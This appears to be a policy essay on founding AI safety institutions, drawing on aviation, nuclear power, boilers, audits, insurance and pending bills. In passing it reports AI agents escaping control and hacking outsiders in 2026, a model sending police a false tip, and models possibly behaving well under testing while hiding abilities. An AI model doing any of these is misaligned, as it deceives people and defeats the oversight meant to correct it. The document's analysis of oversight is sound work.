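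Companies can already have their procedures for managing AI certified by an accredited auditor under an international standard, ISO 42001. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from an audit firm approved by a national accreditation board. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a system for managing risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

### The 31 December deadline

Demand for auditors is about to rise quickly. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, published dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

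| By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls |
| Hire an external auditor | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before their standards must be in place. They also set those standards themselves, so a company could pass an audit by setting an easy one. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Six companies will be looking for an auditor in the same four weeks, and few auditors have experience with frontier models. Some companies may turn to large accounting or security firms, which can check whether somebody reads the monitoring alerts but may struggle to judge whether a model is hiding an ability.

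The deadline still creates paying customers, which most safety institutions lack at the start. A useful contract would give the auditor several years' work, so that it could write a critical first report without losing the job of writing the second. It would also let the auditor publish its main findings without the developer's approval.

Many campaigners don't think voluntary audits are good enough. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

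### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only two would rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
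|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who examines models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| How strict it is | Models must meet government safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |

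Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the bills. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Targeted News Service carried Senator Schiff's announcement of MONITOR.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed published plan for auditors. The July text, which Rep. Trahan's office published, would require two kinds of examination. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks are good enough.

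The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to disclose any important limit on its access. At least every six months, it would send the same report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. According to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

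The weak point is that a developer would hire its own verifier under FRONTIER. The July text bars developers from making payment for the yearly audit depend on its results, but a developer could still choose a more lenient verifier next time, as plants in Gujarat could. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition might produce better tests, but it might also produce easier ones, as it did with credit ratings, unless the government assigned the verifiers or regularly had someone else repeat their work.

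The government would need its own experts to oversee the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes that one line in the bill's definitions creates the office that would license them. The office would then have 180 days to write its main rules. Without expert staff, it would depend on the verifiers much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objects that audits under an earlier draft could expose trade secrets. The July text partly addresses this by letting developers restrict copying and note-taking during the yearly audit and require auditors to read documents on the premises. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to show later what the evidence was, so the developer needs to keep good records as it goes along. *The accounting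 lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late.

### Why insurers can't price a catastrophe

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, is trying to do for AI agents what Hartford did for boilers. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, who used to work at METR. Outside auditors check a customer's agent against the company's standard, AIUC-1, and an agent that passes can get insurance against failures such as leaking data or giving customers false information. Combining testing with insurance works best if the testers lose money when an insured agent fails, so a founder copying this model should make sure they do.

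These failures happen often enough for an insurer to estimate their rate, but catastrophes do not. Suppose an insurer covers 50,000 boilers and sees 50 explosions in a year. If nothing changes, it can expect between about 36 and 64 the next year and set its prices accordingly. Now suppose six AI developers have each operated for three years without an accident costing $10 billion. Those 18 years of combined experience are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any annual risk per developer from almost zero to about 15%. A fair price for $10 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about $1.5 billion a year.

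Reddy compares this with nuclear power, where insurers' own engineers inspect plants. Reactor designs were fairly stable and could fail only in certain physical ways, but AI models change quickly and fail in ways that people understand poorly. Reddy thinks insurers would need standardised safety tests and better ways to see what happens inside a model before they could tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one.

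AI losses could also arrive all at once. A boiler explosion in Ohio doesn't make one in Maine more likely, so an insurer can pay for a few explosions out of everybody's premiums. But if thousands of companies use the same flawed model, they could all file claims in the same week. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

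An insurer also pays only if the policyholder is responsible. Reddy notes that it may be hard to prove a model caused an attack when several people acted between its answer and the harm. And once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a developer, a worse one costs the developer nothing extra, so insurance and lawsuits give it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Reddy suggests a government backstop for losses beyond what insurers could pay, as nuclear power has.

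Even where insurers have plenty of claims, they don't always make customers safer. A 2021 study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. An insurer that asks hard questions about security can lose customers to one that doesn't. Hartford's customers valued the inspection itself, so its approach is harder to copy when customers see security checks as a nuisance.

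BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, lists auditing, certification and insurance linked to safety among its opportunities for new companies. It argues that it is easier for governments to require safety once companies can buy it. The history of boilers fits this argument, since states could require inspections partly because inspectors already existed. But an auditor's sales are a poor measure of how good its audits are, because it can earn more by giving customers the answer they want.

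Ordinary business AI agents are a better place to start than frontier models, because they have many customers and frequent small losses. A founder could persuade one insurer to offer a discount to, say, 200 companies that let a central fund handle the choice and payment of their auditors. The fund would assign auditors to half the companies by lot and let the other half choose from a list. A second auditor would repeat one in five tests in both groups. If the companies that chose their own auditors got better marks, but the second auditor found just as many faults in both groups, the insurer would know which audits to trust when setting its prices.

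## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Most arguments for copying another industry's safety institution rest on the same four premises:

1. The other industry became safer.
2. The institution helped to cause the improvement.
3. The cause would also operate in AI.
4. It would operate soon enough to matter.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four. If a premise is false, the institution might still help AI, but the other industry's record is no longer evidence that it would.

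### How much safer the industries became

Aviation has the clearest record. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

Nuclear power looks good too, but on a less direct measure. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007. People count shutdowns because meltdowns are too rare to count, but reactors with few shutdowns don't always have a low risk of meltdown. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) estimated how often 47 American reactors stopped unexpectedly. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor with the lowest estimated rate was the plant's other unit, which had the same valve flaw as the one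 that melted.

The premise is weaker for the other two fields. No attack using a virus made from mail-order DNA is publicly known, so there is no falling accident rate to credit to DNA screening. In cybersecurity, the number of known flaws keeps rising, partly because people look harder for them.

An institution that finds failures can make its own field look worse. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, cites a survey of companies whose AI agents deal with customers. About 74% had shut down an agent or gone back to an earlier version, compared with 81% of those with the most mature oversight. The essay attributes the higher rate to careful companies noticing more problems, but these companies may also run more agents, or riskier ones.

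### Rival causes of falling accident rates

An industry might set up a team of inspectors in the same decade that it buys better equipment, its regulator tightens the rules, and its staff gain ten years' experience. If accidents halve, all four changes may have contributed. Arnold Barnett of MIT, who worked on the aviation figures, credits collision-avoidance technology, training, the FAA and the NTSB together.

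Comparing countries helps a little in separating the effect of institutions from that of aircraft design. In 2018–22, passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft design can't explain the whole gap. But many of the worse-performing countries are also poorer, with older aircraft and worse-equipped airports, so institutions can't explain all of it either.

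David and colleagues made a more careful attempt for nuclear power. They followed every sizeable American reactor that was running before 1976, and their data ran until 1991 and covered 5,349 periods of operation. For each period they estimated the risk that the reactor would have to stop unexpectedly, allowing for how recently it had refuelled and how long its last stoppage was. The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than before the accident, and 49% lower in 1986–91.

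Experience alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because plants usually learn fastest when they are new, and these improved faster in their second decade. The worst plants also improved most, as one would expect if inspectors concentrated on them. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Some of this difference could be due to luck, if the worst plants had simply had a bad run before the accident, but then the luckiest plants should have got worse, and they didn't.

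This is decent evidence that the reforms after Three Mile Island worked, although David and colleagues say it isn't definitive. It can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both increased their oversight at about the same time. This is a serious limitation for a founder who can copy only INPO.

The profit motive may also have made nuclear plants safer. About half of America's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales. A competitive owner may take better care of a reactor because it earns nothing while the reactor is off. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much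 smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman, writing for LSE (2014), cautioned that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and that nuclear plants will always need strict safety rules.

The chemical industry shows how much the answer can depend on the method. Plants in the Responsible Care programme had accidents in 1.59% of plant-years and other plants in 1.12%, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. This difference could mean that the programme did harm, or that companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used air pollution rules, which they expected to affect whether companies joined but not to affect accidents directly. A company that had to cut its emissions anyway could join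 more cheaply.

On this basis they estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 a year for every 100 plants (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). The programme probably helped, but the 69% estimate is at the optimistic end of the range.

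Random assignment avoids most of these problems. California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but weren't chosen. Inspection cut the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Together with the experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, this is good evidence that outside checks can change what companies do. But both studies concern frequent harms, so neither can show that such checks prevent disasters.

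### Studying only the winners

If 20 industries set up inspection bodies that had no effect, six of the industries might still get safer for other reasons. Those six would become famous case studies, and hardly anyone would write about how the other 14 inspected themselves.

The essay on deployment is open to this objection. It lists nine industries, including aviation, finance and medical devices, in which organisations that use a product need their own safety staff, and it treats this pattern as its strongest evidence. But all nine are mature industries that survived, and the author credits Claude with helping to find eight of them. A fairer test would also include industries that had such staff and stayed dangerous, and industries that became safe without them.

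Founders can reduce the bias by studying failed copies. The Department of Veterans Affairs' abandoned reporting system may be more informative than aviation's successful one. The two systems had almost the same design, so other differences, such as what staff gained by reporting, more likely explain why only aviation's succeeded.

### Which technology AI resembles

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, compared AI with four earlier technologies.

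| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In these entries, Vermeer judges the internet as it was in its early years, when few people foresaw the dangers, and genetic engineering as it was in the 1970s, leaving out biological weapons.

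Vermeer's advice depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and reliant on hardware that can be monitored, governments can borrow from nuclear controls. If the risks are small, private groups can set the standards, as they did for the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap, Vermeer prefers the geneticists' approach, which was to work out rules through scientific bodies that both researchers and governments trusted.

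Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because of what happened with encryption. American export controls didn't stop determined foreigners from getting strong encryption, and the weak versions that companies made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

As of December 2026, AI fits both dangerous cases. The newest models need enormous data centres, but models that anyone can download are only months behind. Hardware controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and the other institutions have to use that time.

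*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics object that AI is software, changes faster than nuclear technology, comes mostly from private companies and is harder to verify. They also object that the world doesn't agree about AI's dangers as it did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can supply concepts, show what won't work, and make ambitious proposals thinkable.

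That is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but a founder who copies INPO because it worked is predicting that the copy will work for AI, which does require similar causes. Hatz also reports the researchers' own warnings that nuclear history is a single case and that nobody can rerun it without a given institution.

### Six differences and what they affect

AI changes faster than reactors or airliners. A certificate or safety case may describe a model the developer has already replaced, and an insurer's records of past losses soon go out of date. Rapid change hardly affects the usefulness of emergency contacts and warnings about single incidents, and inspectors can keep asking the same questions about containment and monitoring.

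Most AI models are also general-purpose. An airliner carries people between airports, so regulators can define a safe flight, but one model may write poems, run a payroll and search for software flaws. This makes it harder to certify a model as safe, to set one threshold for acceptable risk, or to tell a harmful request from an innocent one. It doesn't cause the same difficulty for investigators, who start from a particular event, or for people checking whether a test environment is sealed, which doesn't depend on what the model is for.

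Having only a few developers, all competing fiercely, is most damaging to confidential reporting and peer inspection. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required a great deal of trust because each side risked exposing its secrets. AI companies face the same risk when they let in inspectors from a rival.

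Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* compares AI companies to nuclear operators because a serious accident at one would hurt them all. But Bhardwaj also argues that one reckless company may push the rest to follow, and American nuclear operators weren't in a race like that. A race gives companies a reason to cut corners as well as a reason to cooperate. The small number of leading AI companies makes outside auditing and investigation easier, since agreements with half a dozen of them would cover most of the frontier.

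Models may behave differently when someone is testing them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company programmed the cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less until it was over, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. In AI, the same problem weakens audits, certificates and safety cases that rely on good behaviour in tests. It has less effect on near-miss reports and investigations, which draw on real use, and on barriers that would stop a model whatever it tried.

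Developers also can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Disclosing a flaw in such a model may help attackers more than users, and an order to halt it would achieve little. Testing before release becomes more valuable because that is the last chance to keep the model private. Screening DNA orders still works because it doesn't depend on controlling the model.

Finally, much of the harm from AI arises where people use it. The same model creates different risks when a bank uses it to judge loan applications and when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first. American bank regulators addressed a similar problem in 2011 with guidance that banks should have informed people challenge the financial models they use, even models built by someone else. Inspecting only AI developers would miss harms that arise in use. Reporting and investigation can cover them if users take part,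 as airlines do in aviation. The essay on deployment concedes that developers must themselves control abilities that could help someone cause mass deaths, because no bank or hospital could undo the damage.

### Whether AI has time to learn

Founders have often acted quickly after a shock. The first computer emergency response team, INPO and aviation's reporting system all opened within 18 months of the events that prompted them.

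Most of the improvement that David and colleagues measured came at least six years after the accident, because companies had to retrain staff and redesign control rooms. The industry had 12 full control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. At that pace, an AI institution founded in 2027 would deliver most of its benefit after about 2033. The delay may be shorter in AI, because developers can change software much faster than a power company can rebuild a control room, but a new institution still may not work as soon as it opens.

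A more serious worry is that other industries could learn from their accidents because they survived them. After a plane crash, investigators examine the wreckage and other aircraft keep flying. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be nobody able to apply the lesson. People who expect this kind of failure have good reason to take less comfort from aviation's record, since aviation became as safe as it is by learning from many fatal crashes.

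The usual reply is that people can still learn from smaller failures. The essay on deployment cites a 1931 model by Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, in which there are many minor accidents and far more near misses for every few serious accidents. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 did limited harm, but developers learned from them about weaknesses that a more dangerous system could exploit.

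Studying small failures helps prevent large ones only if both have the same causes. They often do when the cause is a badly sealed test environment or a slow response to an alert. But a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to succeed at behaving badly would produce no small failures beforehand, just as the good record of the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island gave no hint of the plant's faulty valve. To guard against that danger, developers need to deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour and make safety cases that don't depend on a clean record.

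People can also act before an accident, as geneticists did when they paused their riskiest experiments in 1974. Vermeer attributes their success to a small community, a narrow technical question and broad agreement that the risk was real. By contrast, developers ignored a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments, even though many of them had signed it. An agreement on how to seal test environments would be more like the geneticists' pause than a general pause on AI experiments would.

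### Did oversight stop nuclear power?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, that strict oversight crippled a useful industry. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) shows how much licensing slowed. Before a court ruling in July 1971 required fuller environmental reviews, the government took an average of 14 months to issue a permit to build a reactor. Applications already under way at the time of the ruling took 40 months, and later ones took 33. The time to get a licence to operate a finished reactor rose from 21 months to 46 for applications already under way, and kept rising through the 1970s.

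Running a plant became expensive too. American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) estimated the regulatory burden at $60 million a year for the average plant and found at least six plants where it exceeded the profit margin. By the 1980s nobody was proposing new plants in America. Much of the country's electricity came from coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of power than nuclear energy does, so caution about reactors may have led to deaths. An overcautious AI regulator could similarly delay new medicines or better defences against hackers.

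This is a serious argument, but regulation wasn't the only cause. Benson also lists high interest rates, lower forecasts of demand, and construction costs far over budget, although researchers disagree about how much regulation contributed to them. The delays may also have improved safety somewhat. Reactors whose operating reviews took 10% longer later reported about 4% fewer minor safety incidents, though Benson can't establish that the longer reviews were the reason.

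The earlier, friendlier system also helped cause the backlash. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In hearings that began in 1972, critics accused the commission of hiding its own engineers' doubts about emergency cooling. The hearings damaged its credibility, and Congress split up the agency. AI developers who want light regulation therefore have an interest in oversight that the public trusts.

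The charge applies mainly to institutions that can hold up a product until they approve it. Reporting systems, investigators and peer inspectors can't hold up a product on their own, and they can save companies money. David and colleagues estimated that the 27 reactors with significant improvements together saved about $48 million a year on replacement electricity. A founder who wants to build an approval body can limit the danger by giving it a deadline for each decision, a quick appeal process, and enough expert staff to handle both on time.

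## Which gaps matter most and which a founder can fill

Older industries built institutions to perform seven functions, and AI lacks at least part of each. No single founder can fill every gap. Five questions help a founder choose which one to fill.

1. How much harm could follow if nobody performs the function?
2. How strong is the evidence that it works in other industries?
3. How far does AI lack it in December 2026?
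4. Do its supporting conditions exist?
5. Can a private founder start it without a new law?

The table scores each function from 1 to 5 on each question. A higher score is a stronger reason to start an organisation.

| Function | Harm | Evidence | Lack | Conditions | Start | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential near-miss reporting | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Pilots report in large numbers, but an AI engineer has no protection from an employer who guesses who sent the report. |
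| Independent investigation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents, but nobody could have forced it to. |
| Peer inspection | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | No AI developer inspects another, and they share neither liability nor a regulator like the one behind INPO. |
| Shared handling of flaws and emergencies | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Companies fix flaws faster once they are public, and anyone can start a list of emergency contacts. |
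| Screening of orders and customers | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | It might prevent a pandemic, but several organisations already work on it and nobody can count the attacks it has stopped. |
| Outside criticism of safety cases | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Critics could stop a dangerous training run before it starts, but there are hardly any data on whether safety cases work. |
| Auditing, certification and insurance | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | The Gujarat experiment showed how to make auditors more honest, and developers have promised to hire some, but nobody accredits them. |

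Informed people could differ by a point on most of these scores, and some scores can change within weeks. Near-miss reporting would have scored 5 for "Lack" in September. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing couldn't load a practice version of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The federal government acted quickly, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three agencies published guidance that includes ways to report near misses to them.

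*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an AI agent breaking its operator's controls. The guidance is voluntary and addresses companies, so an engineer still has nowhere to report a mistake in confidence. Like NASA, NIST has no power to punish, but Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

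The law does less to support investigations. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

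### Severity or feasibility

Someone who expects a catastrophe soon might give harm triple weight. A founder with one year's funding might give the last two questions double weight, because an organisation has to get started before it can prevent any harm.

| Function | All questions equal (out of 25) | Harm counts three times (out of 35) | Conditions and start count twice (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
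| Flaws and emergencies | 19 | 25 | 28 |
| Criticism of safety cases | 18 | 28 | 25 |
| Auditing, certification and insurance | 18 | 26 | 25 |
| Peer inspection | 17 | 25 | 22 |
| Screening | 16 | 26 | 23 |
| Near-miss reporting | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| Investigation | 16 | 24 | 21 |

Outside critics rank first when severity counts most, and shared handling of flaws and emergencies ranks first when feasibility counts most. Critics and auditors do well under all three weighting schemes, so they are sensible choices for a founder who isn't sure how to weigh severity against feasibility. But the critics' lead is fragile. Lowering their harm score from 5 to 4 would cut their total in the middle column from 28 points to 25, putting them behind auditing and screening.

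Near-miss reporting is the most common proposal, but it scores poorly, mainly because the conditions it needs are missing. If several developers promised in writing not to try to identify or punish engineers who report in good faith, and this raised the conditions score from 2 to 4, reporting's score in the last column would rise to 26, putting it in second place. A founder who cares about near misses should therefore try to get that promise before building any software.

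The founder's experience can matter more than a difference of two or three points in score. For example, a retired accident investigator whom several developers trust should probably investigate accidents, even if another gap scores slightly higher.

### How long other industries took

Industries have usually founded safety institutions after something frightened them, but the delay has varied from weeks to a decade.

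| Triggering event | Institution | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| *Sultana* boiler explosion, April 1865 | Hartford Steam Boiler, 1866 | About 1 |
| Brockton factory explosion, March 1905 | National boiler code, 1915 | About 10 |
| TWA 514 crash, December 1974 | Aviation Safety Reporting System, April 1976 | 1.4 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 0.7 |
| Television exposé of anaesthesia, April 1982 | Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, October 1985 | 3.5 |
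| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | Responsible Care in the United States, 1988 | About 4 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | WANO, 1989 | About 3 |
| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | Offshore safety case regulations, 1992 | About 4 |
| Morris worm, November 1988 | CERT/CC, late 1988 | Less than 0.1 |
| Poliovirus made from mail-order DNA, 2002 | International Gene Synthesis Consortium, November 2009 | About 7 |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Center for Offshore Safety, March 2011 | 0.9 |

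Six of the eleven took about three years or less. That figure is too encouraging, because the table leaves out disasters after which nobody founded anything. It also doesn't measure quality. The Center for Offshore Safety, for example, opened quickly but in a form the presidential commission had warned against.

The institutions that formed fastest needed agreement from only a few people. One military agency could pay Carnegie Mellon for an emergency team, but a national boiler code had to replace rules that states already had. The DNA suppliers were slow partly because they had two rival codes, and perhaps because the poliovirus experiment hadn't hurt anyone.

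Industries have often started practical work before agreeing on standards. Insurers inspected boilers for almost 50 years before there was a national code. Computer emergency teams operated for more than ten years before security flaws had shared identification numbers. Aviation had accident investigators before it had a national reporting system, which the investigators recommended creating. So the requirement that AI developers hire auditors before their own safety standards are due may be less strange than it looks. But the auditors will need as good a reason to be careful as Hartford's boiler inspectors had.

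### Why disasters open opportunities

In political science, a focusing event is a disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997. In his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm could come, it affects an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

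In Kingdon's theory, policy changes when officials notice a problem, somebody has already worked out a solution, and politicians are willing to act. A disaster can draw attention to the problem and sometimes make politicians willing to act, but it can't supply the solution, so people who already have one gain an advantage over people who start working on one afterward.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes prompted more policy discussion than hurricanes, largely because earthquake scientists and engineers were already organised and used each event to press for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates.

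Attention alone often achieves little. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill with American school shootings. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because opposing sides rush to promote their own account of the problem. The paper also cites research finding that a single event is usually not enough. Opportunities for policy change are more likely to arise as experience of a problem builds up, and they end when the public and the press lose interest.

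AI's incidents in 2026 don't fit the definition well, because people often learned of them late. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, but Hoefer reports that the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. An incident that comes to light gradually is less likely to cause the sudden alarm that Birkland describes. But the incidents have accumulated. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, noted in September that agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had each hacked outsiders in separate incidents.

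The official response so far has been quick but mild. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. Mild responses are common. DeLeo and colleagues observe that after disasters, lawmakers often pass laws that mainly send more money to existing programmes, without asking whether those programmes work.

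Having a plan early helped the developers' proposed standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Demis Hassabis's July essay had prompted the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before alarm about AI rose in September. When the public began demanding action, the three companies already had a plan to offer, and people who wanted a stronger body had to argue against it.

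### What to prepare before the next incident

A founder can write most of an institution's design in advance. For an investigative body, this means a budget, a list of people who would leave their jobs to join, a contract for developers to sign, and a page explaining what it would do in its first week. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes a similar proposal for governments, in which developers settle what counts as an incident before one happens.

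The design will be more persuasive with results from a trial. A finding such as "We rehearsed this with two companies in March and one had deleted the logs" is a better argument than a comparison with the NTSB. A trial also gives the founder facts that don't come from the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data while governments were first deciding how to regulate them, though without attributing the same motives to AI companies.

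Different events may persuade different officials to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks which "warning shots", meaning smaller failures that reveal a larger danger, would matter to different decision makers. A security official might act after an AI agent broke into a government network, while a health minister might need to see a model help somebody order a dangerous virus. A founder can prepare a short case for each official and demonstrate some dangers in a controlled test without waiting for an accident.

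People can also draw too narrow a lesson from a disaster. Birkland and a co-author found that the focus on homeland security after the September 11 attacks drew attention away from natural hazards and helped weaken the government's ability to respond to Hurricane Katrina (Scholars Strategy Network, *Thomas A. Birkland*). After a year of AI hacking incidents, governments could similarly neglect biological risks.

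Founders shouldn't rely entirely on accidents. Officials also make important choices when they put a law into practice. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices on its frontier AI law will affect governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A warning may also come only shortly before something much worse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that very rapid AI progress would leave less time to adapt, and recommends keeping emergency plans ready for several extreme scenarios.

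### What each institution needs first

Insurance depends on more of the other institutions than anything else in the table. Besides audits and standards, it needs a record of what has gone wrong. Hoefer argues that incident reports can provide this record, and that evaluators can use them to decide what behaviour to test for, standards bodies to learn which precautions work, and insurers to see which controls reduce risk. A founder who began with insurance against AI catastrophes would have almost none of these audits, standards or records to rely on.

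Near-miss reporting needs a way to pass lessons on, which United's warning in 1974 lacked. A directory of emergency contacts at AI developers could provide one. Its founder could start by gathering telephone numbers, use them first for drills and then for urgent alerts, and collect near-miss reports once people trusted the alerts. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA makes it easier to persuade developers to take the first steps, since it advises them to run drills and create channels for outsiders to report incidents.

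Investigators need preserved records and a company or agency that must respond to their recommendations. Critics need a developer that has written a safety case, and OpenAI is introducing safety cases for its training runs. Both investigators and critics therefore need only one willing company to begin.

Peer inspectors can start without detailed standards, because an experienced engineer can compare a rival's monitoring with their own employer's. But they need someone who will act on a bad report, just as a screening service needs an authority that will investigate the customers it refuses.

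Sometimes a customer will pay the founder to create what's missing, as Chicago's fire insurers did with electrical tests. The lack of standards for AI audits is less of an obstacle if an insurer or developer will pay for two years of work on those standards.

### Who pays at the start

A government sponsor can provide money and authority within weeks, as it did after the Morris worm. It can withdraw both just as quickly, which nearly happened to the list of software flaws and did happen to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Developers also may not confide in a reporting system whose sponsor could punish them. A multi-year contract with an agency that has no enforcement powers reduces both risks.

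Industry dues can pay for engineers whom a government couldn't afford, and companies tend to use what they have paid for. But the members may decide what the body can examine. A founder could ask for three years of dues in advance and let directors who don't work for any member decide what to inspect. Companies will resist this, and the strength of their resistance will give the founder some idea of what they want from the body.

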